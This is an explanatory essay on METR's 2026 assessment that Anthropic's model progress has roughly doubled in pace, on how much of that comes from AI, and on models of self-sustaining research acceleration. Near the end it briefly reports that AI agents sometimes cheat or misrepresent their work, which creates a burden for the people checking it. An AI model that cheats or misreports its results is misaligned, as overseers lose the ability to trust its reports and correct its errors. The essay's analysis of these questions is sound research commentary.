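Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal records of benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic also gave METR measurements from different stages of training, its own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model. METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models.

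METR took no payment, but it used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly for data analysis. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work.

METR chose its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. METR could still describe in general terms what was missing. The redactions covered important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

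### Measuring the pace

The published case rests mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. No single benchmark can track several years of progress, because early models fail nearly every question on a hard test and recent ones answer nearly every question on an easy test. The index gets around this with item response theory, a method that also has a long history in school examinations. It puts models and benchmarks on one scale, so that a model's expected score depends on how far its capability exceeds the benchmark's difficulty. In its simplest form,

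expected score = 1/(1 + e^(D − C))

where C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model exactly level with a benchmark scores 50%. A model two units above it scores 88%, and one four units above it scores 98%, after which further improvement hardly shows.

A model can be scored without running every test, because the scale links them all. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an online explanation of the method. Few tests connect it to the public index, so scores on the two are not directly comparable.

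To measure acceleration, an analyst fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divides the second slope by the first. METR found that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval describes the uncertainty within one analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other choices of method gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also drew on the redacted evidence for its overall judgement of about twice the old pace, and it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

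#### A jump or a steeper slope?

Anthropic's Mythos models are larger than its earlier Opus models, which could make progress look faster than it is. Suppose scores normally rise by 15 points a year, and a one-time move to a larger model adds 7 more. That year's gain would be 22 points, about 1.5 times the usual pace, but the next year's would be 15 again.

Mowshowitz thinks someone looking only at public models could argue that this is what happened. That is harder to argue when unreleased models are included, because their scores kept rising quickly after Mythos arrived. METR could put these models on the same timeline as the others by dating each one from when most Anthropic employees gained access to it.

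dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart to allow for both a jump and a change in slope. With a jump at Mythos, the later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. It was 1.69 times with a ten-week delay for researchers to start benefiting from the new model. dprkay's guess is that Anthropic's pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached about twice the old one only recently. These fits use a handful of models with wide margins of error, so they cannot date the change precisely.

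#### When other developers count too

METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, and METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would mean that some of its apparent acceleration isn't real. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores a poor guide to ability and Anthropic's own trend more reliable.

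Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the public index had already begun to rise 90% faster in April 2024. METR therefore compared the past year with a period that was already fast by historical standards, which makes its result more impressive. But the 2024 change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. Better training methods can evidently speed up progress a great deal with little help from AI.

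### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

Steady growth in training compute does not cause acceleration. If a company trains with four times as much compute every year, the extra compute adds roughly the same number of points each year, so the line stays straight. Compute would make the line steeper only if its growth sped up. METR examined Anthropic's internal records of training compute and is confident that faster compute growth did not cause the acceleration.

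METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and without AI the pace would be about 1.2 times the old one. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain and thinks factors other than AI probably contributed to the first burst of progress in late 2025.

Cotra (2026) notes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that outsiders cannot retrace how METR got from its evidence to 80%, because Anthropic redacted the reasoning. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. METR reported that AI systems cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though researchers described "signs of life". So most of the gain must come from people working with AI.

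Hiring is another possible cause. According to dprkay, METR quotes 11 of Anthropic's researchers. Two named hiring among the main causes, and one of them ranked it first. A third favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted, labelled only as a factor other than AI. But staff numbers, like training compute, have to grow faster than before to cause acceleration. Anthropic's total staff had already been growing about 2.7-fold a year since the end of 2024. The company has not published its number of researchers, which may have grown at a different rate.

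#### Compute for experiments

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes a stronger objection. If AI lets researchers prepare more experiments, their employer has good reason to buy more chips to run them. Tadepalli argues that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

The argument uses Greenblatt's rule of thumb, which gives labour a weight of 0.55 and research compute 0.45. If both inputs quadruple, progress becomes four times as fast. The extra labour alone would make it 2.1 times as fast, and the extra compute alone 1.9 times. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the speedup. If the same split applies to METR's 80%, AI labour contributes about 44%.

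Anthropic may have had good reason to buy chips without buying them faster than before. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, assumes that growth in compute has not accelerated. METR's finding does not settle whether it has, because the finding is about training compute, and labs use most of their research compute for other things, especially experiments.

The two views also differ over what it means for AI to cause a gain. If Anthropic bought extra chips because AI had made its researchers faster, AI arguably caused the whole gain. But the company would still lose much of that gain if it could not get the chips.

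### From overall pace to labour uplift

Researchers' labour is only one of several inputs to AI progress, so doubling the pace of progress takes much more than doubling what researchers can do. Cotra works out how much more in three steps.

Capability depends on what she calls effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the savings from better methods. If training compute grows fourfold a year and better methods provide another factor of four, effective compute grows 16-fold a year. For progress to be twice as fast, effective compute would have to grow 256-fold a year. If training compute still grows fourfold, better methods must provide a factor of 64, which is three years of algorithmic progress at the old pace.

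If methods had contributed two thirds of progress instead of half, algorithmic progress would have to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra estimates that it must be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast, then widens the range to 2–3 times because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Next, she assumes that research labour and experiment compute matter equally, using the Cobb-Douglas function. With experiment compute unchanged,

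U = A^(1/a)

where U is the labour uplift, A is how many times faster algorithmic progress has become, and a is labour's weight. When the weight is 0.5, the uplift is the square of A, or between 4 and 9. Nobody has measured the weight at a frontier lab, and the answer depends heavily on it.

| Labour's weight | Uplift needed to double algorithmic progress | Uplift needed to triple it |
|---|---|---|
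| 0.3 | 10 | 39 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 9 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

Finally, Cotra accounts for discoveries getting harder as the easy ones run out. Suppose a lab has to double its labour every year to maintain its old pace, and hiring provides just enough. At twice the pace, researchers use up two years' worth of easy discoveries in one, so the lab needs four times the labour by the end of the year. Hiring only doubles it, so AI's contribution has to double too, from 4 to 8 at the bottom of Cotra's range. Because Anthropic has had several months of faster progress, she estimates that it needs an uplift of around 10 today, but calls this very uncertain.

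Cotra compares a tenfold speedup to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, which would help more than giving each of them nine extra colleagues. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about 12 times. People have misjudged their own speed before, so these reports add little support for a speedup of this size.

#### How well does the answer fit other evidence?

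A tenfold uplift is far above most other estimates. In April 2026, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called even a fourfold uplift at Anthropic very unlikely. Kwa's central estimate of about 2.5, based on code from the second quarter of 2026, implies that algorithmic progress was about 1.6 times as fast with equal weights. Overall progress would then have been 1.3 times as fast if methods had contributed half of it, or 1.4 times as fast if they had contributed two thirds.

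Part of the gap may reflect real change, since Anthropic's models improved after the period Kwa covered. The rest could come from the starting figures. If the overall pace is only 1.4 times the old one, as METR estimates for all developers, the same calculation gives an uplift between 2.6 and 3.2 before the allowance for harder discoveries. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and 80% of the increase is due to AI, it gives between 3.4 and 4.2. So METR's figures are strong evidence that AI helps Anthropic's researchers a great deal, but they don't show that it makes them ten times as fast.

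The calculation also assumes that labour and compute can replace each other fairly well. At an elasticity of substitution of 0.7 and equal weights, doubling algorithmic progress would take about 5 times the labour, and tripling it about 26 times. At an elasticity of 0.5, extra labour alone could never quite double progress.

Davidson therefore thinks METR's finding rules out the strongest claims that compute holds research back, because the pace has roughly doubled while only labour grew faster. If Tadepalli is right that experiment compute also grew faster, this inference is much weaker. Davidson accepts that a compute shortage could start to matter as labour becomes more abundant.

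### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. As Cotra describes it, Anthropic meets the threshold when two things are true:

- The company observes or expects overall capability progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research.
- AI's role in automating research is a plausible cause, as opposed to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

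In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version, which METR read, was less definite. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

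METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial compared with the uncertainty in either number, but a reader of the public report could reasonably have thought the acceleration was still well below the threshold.

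METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both can be true, because faster research is a reason to prepare for more dangerous models but does not make the current ones dangerous.

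In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Days later, in an amended securities filing of 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, and specifically not on what it had observed from current models.

This claim is weaker than that of Cotra, who reads METR's results as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. A company meets the first condition today if it expects to reach twice its old pace next spring, even if its present pace is only 1.6 times the old one. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is consistent with Anthropic having crossed the threshold or not. METR also measured progress on well-specified tasks, whereas the policy refers to capabilities overall.

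### Doubts about the scores

Reinforcement learning works best on well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that are easy to check. Models could be improving twice as fast at these tasks while their judgement improves at its old pace, and METR considers the link to wider real-world ability uncertain. The finding still matters for AI research, which involves a lot of coding and debugging of this kind, but it is weaker evidence of how soon AI will choose research directions well.

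Anthropic uses many of the index's benchmarks internally, so its researchers may favour changes that raise those scores. A constant amount of such tuning would inflate the scores without making the trend much steeper, so tuning could explain the acceleration only if it had increased since October 2025. That is possible, but METR suggests that Anthropic's models may be less tuned than other companies', which would make tuning a poor explanation.

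The newest models also do so well on many of the benchmarks that those tests can no longer distinguish between them. The index then depends on fewer tests, so each has more influence. Anthropic calculated Claude Opus 4.8's score from 11 evaluations, compared with 25 for earlier launches, according to *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI*. A few unusual results could noticeably change the slope for such a recent period.

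The redacted evidence might resolve some of these doubts or add to them. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that its full case is stronger than the published one. METR is more cautious. It writes that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to put it together.

Anthropic also had conflicting interests in the result. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that it invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, when signs of rapid progress might appeal to investors. They also report that, during the assessment, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. Anthropic's safety policy, however, gave it a reason to prefer a figure below two.

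METR has an interest in keeping its access to AI companies, and acknowledges that criticising redactions could risk that access. But it does not seem to have merely confirmed its expectations. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has published figures on how much its researchers use AI, but no estimate of its acceleration comparable to METR's. dprkay reads one of OpenAI's September charts as showing that a researcher at the 90th percentile of AI use was spending $7,500 a day on it by mid-August, twice as much as five weeks earlier. That would be nearly $1.9 million over a year of 250 working days, more than Anthropic spends on an average employee. dprkay suspects that the chart uses customer prices and that OpenAI's actual cost could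 be about a tenth as much.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's trend in pretraining loss, going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December with Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Loss has fallen over time at both companies.

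Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it is unaffected by tuning a model to benchmarks at that later stage and does not measure any progress made there. Loss also falls when a company simply trains a larger model with more compute, so neither curve can show how much AI has sped up research.

Google DeepMind does not seem to have published anything comparable. METR's estimate for all developers includes models from several companies, but it cannot replace internal data from any one company, because companies release models months after their staff start using them and never release some models.

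Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that outsiders track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how labs divide their compute. Anthropic has published its own figures for all three and plans to let outside evaluators check them. METR planned to examine how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment midway, before METR reached a conclusion.

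## Could AI progress continue without more human researchers?

Progress could continue if AI systems add research labour faster than new ideas get harder to find. Rough estimates from September 2026 suggest that they don't yet, so progress would probably slow if labs stopped adding people and chips. But the estimates are too uncertain to rule out that AI systems already add labour fast enough, and their contribution is growing.

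### Why steady progress has needed more people

In most industries, improving at a constant rate has taken more and more research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured this for computer chips, farming and drug development in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but doing so eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

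Charles Jones, one of the authors, had described this pattern in a 1995 model:

improvement per year = L^k × A^(1 − b)

L is research labour and A is the level of technology. Cunningham and colleagues apply the model to AI by treating A as algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when a lab needs half the training compute to reach the same capability. If k is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress, but k is lower if they duplicate each other's work. The number b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 0, a fixed team improves the technology by the same percentage every year, and if b is above 0, that percentage falls as the technology advances.

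When b is 1, the last term equals 1 whatever the level of technology, so a fixed team adds the same amount each year. Suppose A starts at 1 and the team adds 1 a year. A reaches 2 after one year, 4 after three years and 8 after seven, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. If k is also 1, the team would have to double every year for A to keep doubling every year.

The ratio k/b, the return to research, is the number of times technology doubles for each doubling of research effort during steady growth. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it is about 1 for AI, because algorithmic efficiency and the labs' research inputs have both roughly tripled each year.

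At that rate, efficiency doubles every 7.6 months. If k and b are both 1, and labs stopped adding people and chips and got no help from AI, the next three doublings would take 11 months, 22 months, and more than three and a half years.

Labs can't triple their staff every year for long. Worldwide research effort grows by less than 5% a year, according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo expected AI progress to slow because human labour and training compute would grow more slowly. That expectation didn't account for any help from AI itself.

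### When AI supplies part of the labour

Better algorithms produce more capable models, which can do more of the research that finds better algorithms. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that AI's total cognitive labour is growing over 500 times faster than humans'. Labour that grows this fast can quickly go from a negligible share of research to most of it. If AI did 1% as much research as people and its contribution grew 20-fold a year, it would do 20% as much as people after one year and four times as much after two.

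Whether this makes progress speed up by itself depends on how much labour each improvement adds. Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles. Ideas are now harder to find, so keeping the same percentage pace takes b/k doublings of research effort. Let c be the percentage rise in capability from a 1% rise in efficiency, and u the percentage rise in research effort from a 1% rise in capability. The more capable AI then supplies u × c doublings of effort. Progress accelerates if that is more than enough:

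(k/b) × u × c > 1

Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration, because it requires no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. If the product is below 1, progress slows once those inputs stop growing.

They quantify the condition with the Epoch Capabilities Index. Data on past models suggest that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. If the return to research is 1, a 4.5-point gain has to double research effort, which is about 15% per point in logarithmic terms, or about 17% with ordinary compounding. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition, switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

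The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's research staff later reported getting four times as much done with Claude, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. To meet the threshold, those 16 points needed to multiply research effort by almost 12.

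At 9% per point, AI would still reduce the slowdown considerably. If k and b were both 1 and outside inputs stopped growing, each doubling of efficiency would take about 35% longer than the last, instead of twice as long.

Even 9% is probably too high. It combines a survey about Claude Mythos Preview with a different model's score, and people tend to overstate how much AI helps them. The fourfold gain also applies only to researchers' labour, which is one part of research effort. If labour counts for half and experiment compute for the rest, a fourfold gain in labour only doubles research effort, which adds about 4% per point.

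### Has newer evidence changed the estimate?

The 9% is an average over more than a year of models, and the latest points may add much more to research than the earlier ones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they must be adding more, based mainly on METR's November assessment of Anthropic. Anthropic's scores on its own version of the index had been rising by about 15 points a year, and since October 2025 they have risen by about 29, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026).

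A rough calculation with later figures still gives a result below the threshold. Kwa estimated that AI made Anthropic's researchers about 2.5 times as productive in spring 2026, and Cotra estimated around 10 times in October. At its recent pace, Anthropic would have gained about 13 points between the two estimates. A fourfold rise over 13 points is about 11% a point for labour, or 5% for research effort if labour counts for half. The two estimates come from different methods and the two indexes have different scales, so this only checks whether the newer figures are obviously large enough, and they aren't.

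The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on the return to research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists several published estimates of that return, and the table shows Cunningham and colleagues' threshold under each one.

| Source of the estimate | Return to research | Gain in research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 19% |
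| Cunningham and colleagues' assumption | 1 | 15% |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 12% |
| Language models | 1.89 | 8% |

Under the estimate for language models, a gain of 9% a point would be just enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But that estimate may be too high. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that computing power was growing quickly in the years the estimates cover, so the gains attributed to researchers may include some that came from more chips.

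The return to research effort may also have fallen since then. Cunningham and colleagues note that the share of OpenAI's research compute used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are now growing much faster than they assumed, labs are getting less progress from each doubling of effort, and the threshold is higher than 15%.

METR's finding of faster progress doesn't settle the question either, because Anthropic's staff and chips were growing at the same time. A lab can speed up for years while its staff and chips grow, and still slow down once that growth stops. So the conclusion from September is fragile, but nothing published since has overturned it.

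### Tasks that only people can do

The Jones model treats research labour as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli, gives an example of why this is implausible. The model implies that some number of first-year computing students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

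Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks. AI can do some of them, and only people can do the rest. The tasks depend on one another, so a lab can't make up for neglecting some by doing more of others. As AI takes over tasks, people concentrate on the remaining ones, but those tasks still limit the total. Even with unlimited AI labour, research can't exceed

L × (1/h)^(1/(1 − s))

where L is the research people could do alone, h is the share of tasks that only people can do and s is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The table shows this ceiling as a multiple of what the people could do alone. Tadepalli's main estimate uses an elasticity of 0.61.

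| Share of tasks only people can do | Ceiling if elasticity is 0 | Ceiling if elasticity is 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6 |
| 20% | 5 | 62 |
| 10% | 10 | 370 |
| 5% | 20 | 2,200 |

A fixed number of researchers could support ever-faster progress even if AI never replaces them completely, as long as the share of research that only humans can do keeps shrinking fast enough.

In Tadepalli's model, the share of work that only humans can do shrinks as AI learns to do longer tasks. Tadepalli combines the growth of METR's time horizons with the distribution of task lengths in METR's tests, and estimates that AI takes over about 60% of the remaining human-only work each time the horizon doubles, which happens about every 131 days. After three doublings, about 6% of the original human-only work would remain.

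Better software accounts for 46% of the growth in time horizons, and more training compute accounts for the rest. If labs stopped increasing their training compute, time horizons would take over nine months to double.

To sustain progress, AI has to become able to do more tasks and also use less computing power on each, because a lab with a fixed number of chips would otherwise have to spread them more thinly. Tadepalli calls the first kind of progress capability and the second efficiency, and shows that progress keeps accelerating only if the return to research exceeds 1 for both. Tadepalli's main estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. An efficiency return of 1.07 means that each doubling of research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the doubling required.

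Both estimates have wide margins of error that include values below 1. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different plausible inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a 49% chance, since the result depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The more robust finding is that efficiency was the tighter limit in 80% of simulations. If that is right, how quickly AI gets cheaper to run matters more than how soon it learns the last tasks that still require humans.

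However, the capability estimate looks optimistic. It assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, but many of the tasks that people still do are short and require difficult judgements. For example, deciding whether to scale up a new optimizer may take only an afternoon. Agents also seem to do worse on a lab's real work than on METR's tasks. If AI's judgement improves more slowly than its time horizons, the human-only share will shrink more slowly than Tadepalli estimates.

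The model leaves out the compute used for experiments, and it can't represent research that AI does entirely by itself. If an AI chose experiments far better than any person could, the model could represent that only as a gain in efficiency.

### Why research can't be divided among unlimited workers

AI could do the work of millions of researchers if it became good enough. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day and that a human researcher's daily work corresponds to roughly 500,000 tokens, which implies the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The plausible range is 2 million to 200 million, and the calculation assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

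Twenty million researchers wouldn't make progress thousands of times faster than a few thousand do. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a robot factory trying to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do this in ten minutes with today's tools, because they would have to find possible improvements, make the changes and test them, probably over several rounds.

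AI research has similar delays because each experiment may depend on the result of the last. Suppose a project takes 18 weeks, with six rounds that each need a week of planning and a two-week training run. A million automated researchers might cut the planning to minutes, but the runs would still take 12 weeks, so the project would finish only 1.5 times as fast. Frontier training runs can take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. More chips allow more runs at once but don't shorten a run that can't use them. Faster chips, shorter runs or better predictions from small experiments would help, but these take research too.

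A very large workforce also has to avoid duplicating work, and copies of one AI system tend to think alike. As Trammell puts it, a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. But unlike human staff, copies can all start with the same knowledge and share notes instantly, and they won't leave the lab to start a competitor. Trammell expects a large but limited one-time improvement in coordination when AI takes over from people.

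The usual models don't limit how many researchers can usefully work at once. In the Jones model, k stays the same however large the workforce becomes, so adding enough researchers can produce any rate of progress. Trammell adds a limit that rises as labs develop better ways to divide and combine work. If this limit rises as fast as the AI workforce, it makes no difference. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but less sharply. If it rises only fast enough for ordinary growth, automating research speeds up progress but doesn't make it keep accelerating.

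Nobody has measured how fast the limit rises. Trammell suggests giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model faster, and finding the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work. The test would be fairly cheap and would also measure the benefit of better coordination tools.

### How many people might still be needed?

In the scenario closest to how frontier labs work now, AI would make each researcher more productive, but people would still do essential work throughout a project. Labs would still gain from hiring. If AI made everyone four times as productive, a new recruit would add as much as four did before, as long as there were enough chips for the extra experiments. Training researchers would remain worthwhile, and a country that attracted them would gain more from each one than it does today.

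A small group might instead direct research that AI mostly carries out. Each person could then matter more, because the ceiling in Tadepalli's formula rises in proportion to the number of people. If AI labour were abundant and people were the bottleneck, a lab could double its research by doubling its number of suitable staff. In most of Tadepalli's simulations, however, AI labour is still the tighter limit, so the lab would gain more from extra chips or cheaper AI than from more people.

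Either way, labs would compete for people with excellent judgement and have little use for average programmers. Immigration policy would matter mostly for a few hundred or a few thousand people. Each company would find it harder to justify training people, because most trainees would never reach the top group, but somebody would have to train the next generation of directors.

The last possibility is that AI research needs no human input at all. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) recounts, he wrote in 1965 that "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". Good thought this would lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI would quickly leave human intelligence far behind.

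Full automation wouldn't guarantee that progress accelerates, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could grow faster than AI improves. If AI labour grows in proportion to A, progress accelerates only if the return to research is above 1. Chan and colleagues work through a favourable case, using averages from three areas of AI research in which k is 1.40 and b is 1.01. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, and what would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks.

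That calculation leaves out shortages of compute and data. A k of 1.40 also means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. This seems unlikely because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, and the estimate may again reflect the growth of computing power. If the return were 0.83, as estimated for chess, fully automated research would slow down over time unless labs kept adding chips.

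If AI did all the research, training or attracting more human researchers would no longer speed up progress, even if progress were slow. Chips and electricity would determine which company or country led. People with research training could still be valuable for checking whether AI systems are safe or for advising governments. A student who starts a doctorate in 2026 will probably finish around 2032, so even a few years' difference in when full automation arrives could decide whether that training ever helps speed up AI progress.

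### What forecasters and researchers expect

In the latest update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, every author said that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless labs deliberately slowed down. They mean AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. A company might still do better with both, so the update, published in November 2026, doesn't rule out a role for human researchers.

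Lifland and colleagues reach similar dates by several methods. They get July or September 2027 by extending the recent trend in research taste, late 2027 by extending Anthropic's figures for the share of its research that AI does, and mid-2028 by extending staff members' reports of their own productivity. Their full model, restricted to scenarios that match METR's findings, gives a median of February 2027.

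These methods give similar results partly because they rely on much of the same evidence, most of it from Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest influence on their forecast. They use it to calculate that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast put the chance of a speedup that large by November at less than 4%. If METR's estimate is too high, or if the speedup is mostly limited to tasks with clear answers, their forecast is too early.

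The group's earlier forecasts have also moved a lot. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a lab's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, hardly changed their dates in August, and the large change came in November. Revising a forecast on new evidence is sensible, but revisions this large suggest that the next one could be large too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is slightly less likely than not, and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

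Researchers were more divided a year earlier. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people from labs, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first speeds up coding, then handles parts of projects and finally does research by itself. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could repeatedly improve itself, but 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth.

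In interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers at frontier labs mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected it to need new breakthroughs. Lab staff said they had watched earlier objections to AI progress fail one after another. Some academics said their field rewards scepticism, and sceptics pointed out that labs have to impress investors. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and chose many through personal contacts, so the interviews don't show how common each view is. The interviews also took place before most of the progress in research agents.

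Interviewees in eleven interviews cited limited compute as a reason for doubt. A shortage of chips could slow research, but it wouldn't necessarily keep researchers in their jobs. Each experiment would be more valuable, so choosing experiments well would matter more, and the best at choosing them could be a person or an AI system.

The need for judgement is a stronger reason to expect that people will stay necessary. Fifteen of the researchers distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and many thought that having ideas would be harder to automate. One doctoral student argued that most ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, while AI tends to learn what is typical. Newer results weaken this argument but don't refute it. Cunningham and colleagues cite a test by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for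 models released in 2025. But the test involved choosing the next step in an existing project, which is easier than recognising a new approach that will take years to produce results.

Two of the researchers thought checking was the real problem, because AI can produce ideas far faster than anyone can tell which are good. Chan and colleagues note that agents also sometimes cheat or misrepresent their work. If 1,000 agents each produced ten results a day and a person needed 15 minutes to check each one, the lab would need more than 300 full-time checkers. AI can do much of the checking, but then people have to decide how far to trust its checks.

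Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. But the remaining work may be the hardest to hand over. Cunningham and colleagues point out that regulation or slow adoption could also keep people in research jobs even after AI can do those jobs equally well at the same cost.
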